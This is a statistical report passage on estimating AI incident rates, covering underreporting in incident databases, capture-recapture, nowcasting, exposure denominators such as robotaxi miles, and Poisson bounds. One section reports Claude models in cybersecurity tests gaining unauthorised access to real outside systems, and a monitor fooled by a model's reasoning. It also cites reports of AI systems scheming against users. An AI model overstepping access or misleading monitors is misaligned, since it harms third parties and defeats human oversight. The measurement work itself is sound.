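The definition of the phases makes this result look slightly worse than it is. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules put such months in a separate phase. The DMV record was never in that phase, so the two records could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months, they agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. That agreement is still too weak for anyone to rely on the AIID to tell whether collisions were rising or falling.

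The DMV and AIID records diverged after October 2023, when a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet. Cruise suspended its operations, and its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. The AIID's count rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage. The rise could be due to chance, but the AIID's count did not reflect the fall in Cruise's collisions.

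The correlation is low partly because of missing reports and partly because the two records cover different vehicles and places. The AIID's 75 entries on autonomous vehicles include events outside California, crashes of Teslas that a human driver was supposed to supervise, and events that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software. These entries would weaken the correlation even if the AIID had caught every driverless collision in California. Abraham and colleagues separately read the entries that remained after excluding Teslas and other states. They could tell when Cruise arrived in California and when it left, but these are changes in how much companies drove, not in how safely they drove.

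Comparing totals largely avoids this objection. The DMV data contain 793 collisions. Even if each of the 75 AIID entries described a different one, the AIID would have recorded less than 10% of them, and the true share must be lower because many entries describe something else. The mismatch in coverage is a good reason to distrust the correlation of 0.123, but the AIID still misses most collisions, probably minor ones especially. Other kinds of AI failure may well be less likely to be reported, because a crash on a public street has witnesses and an identifiable owner, while a chatbot's bad advice may have neither.

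### Estimating the total from two lists

Few other AI systems have a mandatory record to serve as a benchmark. Capture-recapture, a method for counting wild animals, can sometimes estimate a total from two incomplete lists instead. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m of them, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose list A has 120 incidents, list B has 200, and 60 are on both, so B contains half of A's incidents. If B is equally likely to contain any incident, whether or not A has it, then B should also contain half of all incidents, so the estimated total is 120 × 200 ÷ 60 = 400. The two lists together contain 260 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 140 on neither.

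Two databases that both draw on news fail this condition. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happened and journalists covered 400 of them. List A picks up 30% of the covered incidents, and list B independently picks up 50%. As before, the lists contain 120 and 200 incidents and share 60, so the formula gives 400. This is the correct number of incidents in the news, but it leaves out the 600 that journalists didn't cover.

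A two-list estimate can be far too low when both lists tend to miss the same events. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while a separate program counted every action. Partway through, Theodoro simultaneously shut down the components that carried two of the logs, so the logs tended to lose the same actions. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, of which about 56 on average appeared in neither log. The two-list estimate was too low by 54 on average, so it accounted for almost none of the missing actions. Its 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs.

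Theodoro then added a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each run, which did not pass through those components. With this record, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them as failures would make it 269 of 300. The experiment used a single test setup, but the difference between the results with and without this record is too large to depend on such details. For AI incidents, a similarly independent list would have to come from a source that does not depend on journalists, such as hospital records or insurance claims.

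Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the analyst recognises only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 400 to 600. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used a language model to merge the AIID, the AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into 9,001 incidents. They instructed it to keep records apart when in doubt, because they preferred leaving a duplicate to erasing an incident. That rule is sensible for their dataset, but it would inflate a capture-recapture estimate. Duplicates are common. In the OECD monitor, Mengesha and colleagues found 8 matches for the self-harm question in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and stories about many people at once, one incident remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

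Merged datasets can also omit the overlap between databases, which the formula requires. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They excluded duplicates and credited each incident to one database, so these figures don't show how many incidents appeared in more than one.

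Companies' own reports could provide a second list, but so far they contain few incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the filings that listed companies make to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. The filings only have to cover what matters to investors, so the low share is weak evidence of what the companies knew. The new mandatory reports may be more useful, but in California only officials will see the names needed to match them to news reports. Companies may also be more willing to report incidents that the press has already found.

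### Bounds on the missing share

An analyst who cannot defend an exact estimate can assume only a range for the share of incidents that are missing. If that share is s, then

true count = recorded count ÷ (1 − s).

If the 260 incidents on the two lists arose from 100 million uses of a system, the recorded rate would be 2.6 per million. If between 50% and 95% of incidents are missing from the lists, the true count is between 520 and 5,200, and the true rate is between 5.2 and 52 per million. Raising the maximum missing share from 95% to 99% raises the upper limit from 52 to 260 per million. With a range from 50% to 99.5%, the highest rate is 100 times the lowest. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the ratio exceeds 100.

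Knowing only bounds on the missing share also limits what a record can show about trends. If the recorded rate doubles to 5.2 per million the next year, and between 50% and 95% of incidents are still missing, the new true rate is between 10.4 and 104 per million. That range overlaps the previous year's, so the true rate may have doubled, stayed the same or fallen. To conclude that it doubled, the analyst must assume that the missing share was the same in both years, which is a much stronger assumption than the 50% to 95% range.

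The same reasoning applies to the share of incidents of a given kind. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) suggest analyzing incident databases with a method of Manski's for selectively missing data. Suppose 52 of the 260 recorded incidents, or 20%, injured someone, and the true total is 400. If none of the 140 unrecorded incidents caused an injury, the true share is 52 ÷ 400 = 13%. If all of them did, it is 192 ÷ 400 = 48%. Further analysis of the 260 can't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes entirely from the other 140.

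Bounds can be narrow when the analyst has good reason to restrict the assumptions. Theodoro also calculated intervals that allowed for limited dependence between the logs and the record of changes. The intervals that assumed full independence were 24 actions wide on average and contained the true number of actions in 250 of 277 runs. Theodoro then allowed the odds that one source contained an action to be up to 1.5 times as high when the other source contained it. The average width rose to 40 actions, and the intervals contained the true number in 271 runs. But Theodoro chose the limit of 1.5 after seeing the results, and nobody knows a comparable limit for two incident databases.

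### Reports that arrive late

Some incidents are missing only because nobody has reported them yet, so counts for the most recent months are too low. For the AIID's autonomous-vehicle entries, the average delay between incident and report was 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, but a few cases that surfaced much later raised the average to 17 days.

The correction, which statisticians call nowcasting, divides each recent month's count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. If 40% of reports usually arrive within a month and last month has six incidents so far, the estimate is 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15. Abraham and colleagues corrected the last six months for vehicles and the last four for deepfakes. They multiplied the newest month of deepfake incidents by up to five, so one extra report could add five incidents to the estimate.

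The method relies on reporting delays staying the same, but delays for deepfakes have changed. Incidents from before 2019 often took years to enter the AIID. Some of the apparent shortening since then may be an illusion, because an incident from 2025 that comes to light in 2028 is not yet in the data. Nowcasting also cannot correct for incidents that nobody reports, because it estimates the usual delay from reported incidents.

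### What correction factors rest on in medicine

Medical researchers have measured reporting probabilities for decades. Doctors in many countries can report suspected adverse drug reactions (harmful responses to a medicine) to a national system. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At a reporting probability of 6%, the actual number of reactions is about 17 times the recorded number.

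The median hides large differences, even among severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives these examples:

| Reaction | Cases found by other means | Share reported | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in Canada over six years | 674 | 4% | 25 |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 81 | 71.6% | 1.4 |
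| Anaphylaxis from medicines other than antimicrobials | 80 | 47.5% | 2.1 |

An analyst who applied the Australian factor for skin reactions to the Canadian record would underestimate the number of cases about eighteenfold. The Canadian figure also shows that even the most serious events can go unrecorded.

Each factor depends on a second, fuller count of the same kind of event, which researchers obtained from hospital files or by monitoring patients. The exposure behind the two counts also has to match. For two eye medicines, *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that an active study found per 10,000 daily doses used.

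The finding that doctors' reports miss 94% of drug reactions therefore does not justify multiplying an AI incident count by 17. A doctor knows which drug the patient took, is trained to recognise reactions and has an official place to report them. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system may not know that it made the decision. For most kinds of AI incident, there is also no fuller count to compare the reports with. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched the social network X for accounts of AI systems scheming against their users, concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can tell how much higher without developers' internal monitoring data.

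### Why selective reporting is worse than a constant shortfall

A record that always misses the same share of incidents can still support comparisons. Suppose two equally used systems cause 100 and 200 incidents, and the record includes 10% of each. It shows 10 and 20. Both counts are far too low, but the second system correctly appears twice as dangerous as the first. If the record instead includes 20% of the first system's incidents and 5% of the second's, it shows 20 and 10, and the first system wrongly appears twice as dangerous.

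A modest difference in reporting between two groups can distort a comparison of them. After the 1991 Gulf War, researchers found 0.57 cases a year of the nerve disease ALS per 100,000 deployed US military personnel, and 0.38 among those who had not been deployed. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) estimated the cases missing from the lists and raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44. By that estimate, the original lists included about 75% of the cases among deployed personnel and 86% among the others, and the correction increased the ratio between the two rates from 1.5 to 1.7.

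A few missing events of one kind matter most when an analyst wants to know what share of all events are of that kind. For example, restoring the 39 misfiled fires to HSE's leak record tripled the recorded share of releases that ignited.

AI incident records are selective in several ways. Mengesha and colleagues note that news databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harms, and Allmendinger and colleagues add that large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented. Users who post about scheming on X are probably more technically skilled than most, and professional developers may be unable to share what they saw because it is confidential. These biases affect the comparisons people want to make, such as between companies, kinds of harm or years, and a single correction factor cannot remove them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies a similar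 bias in the misuse figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, because a company that invests more in detection finds more incidents. Developers' logs could reveal much of what the news omits, though developers can also miss incidents when they search them.

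## What to divide AI incident counts by

To turn even a complete count of incidents into a rate, someone has to divide it by the exposure, which outsiders usually have to guess. Suppose a database contains 50 incidents with customer-service chatbots over two years, and an analyst guesses that companies had 10,000 such chatbots running throughout. The exposure is then 20,000 system-years, and

rate = 50 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0025, or 0.25% per system-year.

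With 50 events, the 95% interval runs from about 0.19% to 0.33%. It looks narrow because the formula treats the 10,000 chatbots as a known number. The rate would be 0.025% if companies really ran 100,000 chatbots and 2.5% if they ran 1,000, both far outside the interval. If the 10,000 is wrong, collecting more incidents would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

The number of AI systems is also a doubtful measure of exposure, because a chatbot for a village bakery and one for a bank with millions of customers each count as one system. A unit of exposure works well if doubling the number of units roughly doubles the expected number of events. Flange-years come close to meeting this condition. For chatbots, conversations would probably come closer than systems.

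### Crash reports and miles driven

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers automated vehicles the one field of AI that largely avoids the problem. Companies know how far their cars drive, and the chance of a crash grows roughly in proportion to distance.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions, while a "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls speed but needs a human driver to watch the road. A crash counts if either system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* sets out the rules in force since 16 June 2025.

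| Crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Lesser crash with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

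The previous version required reports of every crash involving an automated driving system, however slight, and of Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. The new rules alone could therefore cause a fall in reports after June 2025. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, objected to dropping the towing cases and argued that the government should strengthen the programme instead.

Federal crash counts also lack a denominator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the agency does not adjust its counts for exposure. The agency warns that one company may report more crashes than another because its cars travel farther. The Level 2 counts also depend on how manufacturers learn of crashes. Some receive data from the car almost immediately, while others find out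 only if the owner contacts them, so a company with better data can appear to have more dangerous cars.

NHTSA's reporting rules, which Santoro lists among the things that make crash rates possible, supply crash counts but not miles driven. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report their autonomous mileage every year, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its driverless miles by city. By March 2026 Waymo's totals were about 81 million miles in Phoenix, 67 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 52 million in Los Angeles, 16 million in Austin and 5 million in Atlanta. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule that would identify measures for tracking the safety of automated driving, and NHTSA could use that rule to require mileage reports too.

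### Disputes over the human comparison

In September 2026 Waymo updated its own comparison with human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that over 271 million driverless miles the company's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. If 841 is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, and Waymo had about 185, or 0.68 per million miles.

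An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), released in July, covered roughly 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). If that 4.06 and the other study's 3.8 injury crashes described the same human drivers, more than nine in ten crashes would injure someone. The studies must therefore have used different definitions of a crash or different groups of human drivers, so one study's rate for Waymo can't be compared with the other's rate for humans.

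The result also depends on where the cars drive. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the IIHS found Waymo's crash rate to be 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the overall result. Suppose a fleet drove only in Phoenix and San Francisco, and human drivers crashed equally often in both. With half its miles in each city, its overall reduction would be about 56%. Driving nine-tenths of its miles in Phoenix would raise that to about 72%, even if the cars drove no better in either city.

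Other disputes concern the human benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, so motorway driving would need a different benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers an earlier 56.7 million miles, derives the human rates from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. Police never hear about some human crashes, while Waymo must by law report even fairly minor ones, so uncorrected figures make human drivers look safer than they are. Any corrected comparison depends on an estimate of the share of human crashes that goes unreported.

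Crashes can also be counted per ride or per mile with a passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 and that nearly half of its miles now carry no passenger. If exactly half were empty, 1.28 crashes per million miles would be 2.56 per million miles with a passenger. Empty miles also affect the injury comparison, because an empty car has no occupant to injure. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but part of the reduction may be unrelated to how well the car drives.

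The counts are small for the worst crashes. Waymo's figures to March 2026 show 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 47 fewer, which implies about three crashes where about 50 were expected. The reduction was 95% by September, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo gives 95% intervals for its crash rates and leaves out cities where it has driven too little for a statistical comparison.

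These disputes matter, but they involve much less uncertainty than the chatbot example, where the guessed number of chatbots could be wrong by factors of ten. Waymo's mileage is known, so the disputes are about which roads and crashes to compare. The reductions of 35% in San Francisco and 82% in Waymo's own total correspond to 65% and 18% of the human crash rate, which differ by less than a factor of four.

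### A flat count and a falling rate

Dividing by mileage can also change the apparent trend in a news-based record. Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage figures for December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, the AIID's monthly count of autonomous-vehicle incidents was almost flat, with a slope of −0.007 incidents per month. When they divided the counts by millions of autonomous miles, the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. They conclude that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents.

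The evidence for a falling rate is weak. The p-value was 0.274, so if the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a slope at least that steep about 27% of the time. The calculation also appears to divide AIID entries from inside and outside California by Californian miles alone. A decline in news coverage could produce the same slope.

The result still shows that the raw count can mislead. Readers could easily take a flat incident count in the AIID as a sign that the technology isn't improving. Once the miles driven are known, the same count is compatible with either a constant or a falling rate per mile, and the data are too sparse to tell which.

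### Three denominators for the same harm in hospitals

Medicine lacks an equivalent of the mile. Santoro compares three candidates:

- A model output is anything the AI system generates, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it.
- An AI-assisted decision is a documented case in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds.
- A patient encounter counts if an AI system is active in any way, even without the clinician's knowledge.

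Suppose a hospital uses AI in 10,000 patient encounters in one year. Each encounter involves 300 model outputs and five AI-assisted decisions. Over the year, 20 patients suffer harm that investigators link to the AI.

| Denominator | Number in the year | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 3,000,000 | 6.7 per million |
| AI-assisted decision | 50,000 | 4 per 10,000 |
| Patient encounter | 10,000 | 2 per 1,000 |

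All three rates are correct, but they change for different reasons. If the hospital sets its software to recalculate every risk score twice as often, the number of outputs could double while the same 20 patients are harmed. The rate per output would then halve, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the lower rate. If the hospital instead installs a harmless AI scheduling tool that runs during another 30,000 encounters, the rate per encounter would fall from 2 to 0.5 per 1,000.

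Assisted decisions are harder to inflate, because each one requires a clinician to respond. Santoro notes that most electronic health records do not mark which decisions involved AI, but that better logging could fix this. However, a count of decisions leaves out missed alarms. If a system fails to raise an alarm about a sick patient, it makes no recommendation for a clinician to respond to, so the denominator omits the case even though the harm belongs in the numerator. A count of model outputs would include the missed alarm as a risk score that was too low. But a single hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, and current hospital systems don't keep the records needed to trace an injury to one of them. Encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing data.

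The best denominator depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to keep a diagnostic tool needs to know the rate of harm per assisted decision and the rate in similar decisions made without AI. Santoro stresses that even a perfectly measured rate cannot show that the AI caused the harm, because patients also suffer harm in ordinary care. Waymo's crash rate would be equally hard to interpret without the rate for human drivers.

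Santoro also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway. In the invented hospital, the overall rate of 2 per 1,000 encounters could combine a rate of 1 per 1,000 in one group's 8,000 encounters with a rate of 6 per 1,000 in another group's 2,000. The hospital could detect this difference only if it knew how many encounters each group had.

For hiring, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but one company may screen a thousand times as many people as another. Calculating a rate of discrimination requires the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, which neither employers nor software vendors have to disclose.

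### Dividing by an index of usage

Even when nobody publishes exposure data, an analyst can ask whether incidents are growing faster than use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company did this for the most advanced general-purpose AI in an appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. It modeled its approach on road deaths per vehicle mile, but aimed only to find the direction of the trend.

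The company built two indices for 2023 to 2025 and set each series to 1 in 2023 where data existed. The incident index is the average of four series: relevant AIID entries, lawsuits, and one series each for OpenAI and Anthropic, based on figures such as complaints received, accounts banned and content reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The usage index is the average of five: users of Google's Gemini, users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (units of text) that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice, to balance the consumer figures.

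By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26. Their ratio is

3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196,

so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years.

The insurance company then repeated the calculation without one or two of the series. Leaving out the AIID gave a ratio of 0.309 in 2025, and leaving out ChatGPT's users gave 0.112. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version that excluded both the AIID and the lawsuits, which left the AI companies' own disclosures as the only incident data. The company attributes this rise to missing data for 2023. All 45 versions reuse the same nine series, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 45 independent results would be.

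A comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than the combined index, which fell by more than half per year on average. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by 12.5%. The moderation figures still depend on how hard OpenAI searches, but both parts of the ratio describe the same product.

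The appendix is candid about other weaknesses:

- Three annual figures are too few to establish a statistical trend.
- The incident index combines harm that happened, misuse that companies stopped and allegations in lawsuits.
- User numbers do not show how much each person uses a system.
- Models that reason at length process far more tokens for a small gain in performance, and Google's total is inflated because the company runs AI on every search.
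- Most of the usage series describe consumers, although the insurers mainly want to know about businesses and AI agents.

A fall in reporting is the most serious alternative explanation. If the share of incidents that enter the record had dropped from 5% to 1%, that alone would produce an 80% decline with no change in safety. According to the appendix, the AIID's share has probably fallen, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that for chatbot conversations about self-harm it rose 3.6-fold from 2024 to 2025. If reporting can move in opposite directions for different harms, an index that pools them cannot separate changes in safety from changes in reporting. The index supports the claim that usage has grown much faster than recorded incidents, but it cannot provide a failure frequency, because it is measured relative to 2023 and not in events per conversation.

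### Six runs in 141,006, or seven in 481 million

Developers can avoid many of these proxies by searching their own logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) presents the results of one such search. In each incident, a Claude model that was taking a cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems outside the test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six runs of this kind, belonging to three incidents. The rate is

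6 ÷ 141,006 = 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one run in about 23,500.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, a single run from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of subagents (AI agents that do part of another agent's task) and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, with seven runs in total, and nothing else as severe.

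| Denominator | Number | Runs with the event | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs in which internet access was possible, first search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts flagged for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | about 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The first and last rates differ by a factor of about 2,900, although the numerator grew by only one. In most of the added transcripts, the event had little or no chance of occurring. A model that solves a mathematics problem without an internet connection cannot break into another company's systems, so counting that session as exposure is like including the hours cars are parked when calculating a crash rate per hour.

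The rates lead to different predictions. Suppose Anthropic doubled its cybersecurity tests and changed nothing else. The first rate predicts about 12 such runs instead of six. The last rate predicts almost no increase, because another 141,006 transcripts add only 0.03% to 481 million. If Anthropic instead closed off all internet access, the exposure for the first rate would be zero and so would its prediction, while the last rate would still predict seven. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

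Even the first denominator is probably too broad. All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, and many of the 141,006 runs may have given the model no reason to look beyond the test. When Anthropic recreated some of the circumstances in a simulation, one of the models involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. That figure is a probability per occasion in a very specific situation, not a yearly rate.

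Hours might be a better measure of exposure than runs. Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave the model far more opportunity to cause an incident than a ten-minute test would. Four of the runs were repeats of one test and affected the same organisation. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or about one in 47,000.

The first search found three of the four incidents now known, and six of the seven runs. Four incidents are too few for a reliable estimate of how much such searches miss, and the wider search may have missed some too. Anthropic found that one type of automated monitor would have missed one of the incidents, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The denominator for the first search should also include the transcripts it overlooked. If there were as many of these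 as in the original set, the rate would be seven in 282,012, or about one in 40,000. This correction is much smaller than the gap between the first and last rates, so for these events the definition of exposure affects the rate more than the missed incident does.

### Who can see the exposure

A company that runs its own models often already has the denominator. Anthropic could count 481 million transcripts because it had stored them, and it could pick out the 141,006 runs because its records showed, with some mistakes, which tests might have had internet access. Without this data, an outsider could not have calculated any of the rates in the table, even with a perfect list of the incidents.

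| Exposure | Who can count it now | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | Robotaxi companies | Waymo's totals by city; companies' annual reports to California |
| Miles with Level 2 assistance switched on | Manufacturers whose cars send back enough data | Not part of NHTSA's reports |
| Chatbot conversations | The company that runs the chatbot | Some totals, such as ChatGPT's daily messages, and occasional figures by topic |
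| Agent runs, by the tools and access the agent had | The developer or the business that runs the agent | Only what a company chooses to publish, as Anthropic did |
| Hiring decisions that AI influenced | Employers and software vendors, if they log them | No required disclosure |
| AI-assisted clinical decisions | Few hospitals, because most health records do not mark them | Almost nothing |

Outsiders are most likely to get usage totals, which are often the least useful figures. For harmful advice about suicide from ChatGPT, the useful denominator is the number of conversations about suicide rather than the number of messages per day, because most messages have nothing to do with the subject. Only OpenAI can count those conversations directly. For agents, the useful denominator is the number of runs in which the agent could send money, change files or reach the internet.

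A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot count how often other people run the model on their own machines. A business that builds a product on a developer's model may also know things the developer does not, such as whether a person approved an agent's action before it took effect.

Outsiders can sometimes get access by contract. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers work with AI model providers to track each policyholder's usage, because it can rise abruptly when a business moves from a trial to everyday operation. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened. METR can therefore examine runs in which nothing went wrong, which make up nearly all of the denominator.

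## Estimating a rate from few events or none

Anthropic searched its own logs and counted the exposure, which most incident records lack, but it found only four incidents. If the company had repeated the same tests with the same underlying rate, chance could easily have produced one incident or seven. An estimate from so few events needs a range, which statisticians usually calculate with the Poisson distribution.

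### The Poisson model

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count. If events happen at a rate λ over an exposure T, the expected count is μ = λT, and

P(k events) = e^(−μ) μᵏ ÷ k!

Suppose an AI agent causes 0.3 serious failures per million runs, and a company runs it 10 million times a year, so the expected number of failures is three a year. The probability of no failures in a year is 5%, of one 15%, of two 22%, of three 22%, of four 17%, and of five or more 18%. A manager who saw one failure this year and five the next might look for a cause even though the agent had not changed.

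The model assumes that events are independent, so that one does not make another more likely, and that the rate is constant. Leaks from flanges on different platforms are nearly independent, but their rate fell over the years, which is why Bain's choice of period mattered so much. If the rate changes during the period, the count still estimates the average rate. For AI systems, that average may not describe any version still in use.

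### Intervals for small counts

The table gives exact 95% intervals for the expected count.

| Events seen | 95% interval for the expected count | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | – |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 14 |
| 4 | 1.09 to 10.24 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 3.8 |

For three events, the upper limit of 8.77 is the expected count at which three or fewer events would have only a 2.5% chance of happening. The lower limit of 0.62 is the expected count at which three or more would have only a 2.5% chance. Taking 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the observed count fails for such small counts. For three events, this shortcut gives a range of −0.4 to 6.4, but an expected count cannot be negative.

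Dividing the limits by the exposure gives limits on the rate. Three failures in 10 million runs give an interval of 0.062 to 0.877 per million runs. The 95% means that if analysts calculate many such intervals and the assumptions hold, at least 95% of them will contain the true value. Bain wanted ten leaks before calculating a flange rate, but even ten leave the rate uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction.

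Small counts also make it hard to detect trends. If the rate stayed the same over two years with equal exposure, 14 incidents would split as unevenly as four and ten, or more so, 18% of the time. A rise from four incidents to ten is therefore weaker evidence of growing danger than many readers would assume.

A few events can support a strong conclusion when the expected number was much larger. Waymo had roughly three serious-injury crashes, compared with about 50 expected from human drivers. If the figure of 50 is correct, the interval for the reduction is 82% to 99%.

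### No events and the rule of three

When no events have occurred, dividing events by exposure gives a rate of zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites earlier work by Quigley and Revie, who consider that estimate inadequate for anyone who wants to avoid risk. It is more useful to ask how high the rate could be before a record with no events would be surprising.

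If the rate is λ, the probability of no events in exposure T is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and λ ≈ 3 ÷ T.

This is the rule of three. The table's upper limit for zero events is 3.69 rather than 3 because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit.

The rule became known through medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), crediting the Canadian statistician Hanley. If none of n patients has a complication, the upper 95% confidence bound on the risk per patient is 3/n when n is above 30. After 50 operations of the same kind without a death, a surgeon can therefore rule out only a risk of death above about 6%.

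The same arithmetic determines how many tests an AI developer needs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that 29 trials without a failure put an upper bound of 10% on the failure rate, 299 a bound of 1%, and 2,995 a bound of 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials. The framework also requires evaluators to fix the highest tolerable rate before testing. Otherwise they could run as many trials as they could manage and then declare the resulting bound acceptable.

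*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests a system in which language models translate plain-language descriptions into a formal language for engineering designs, then correct any errors the system reports. The first attempt succeeded in 309 of 604 cases, and all 604 succeeded after corrections. The paper therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence, which matches 3 ÷ 604. It limits this claim to similar prompts and the mixture of four models tested.

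For catastrophes the exposure is much smaller. Suppose five developers have each operated for three years without causing one. That makes 15 developer-years, and the upper bound is

3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 catastrophes per developer-year.

At that rate the five developers together would cause one catastrophe a year. The clean record cannot exclude this at 95% confidence, because three years without a catastrophe would still happen 5% of the time. A fourth clean year would lower the bound only to 0.15. The record is evidence against claims that a catastrophe is nearly certain every year, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the rate is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

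Showing that a rate is below 10⁻⁶ per year takes 3 ÷ 10⁻⁶, or three million, unit-years without an event. Five developers would need 600,000 years to accumulate that much exposure. If one event occurs in that time, the required exposure rises to 4.7 million unit-years. Even the survey of LPG vessels behind HSE's rupture frequency, which found no catastrophic failures in 280,000 vessel-years, gives an upper bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per vessel-year, more than five times the value HSE uses.

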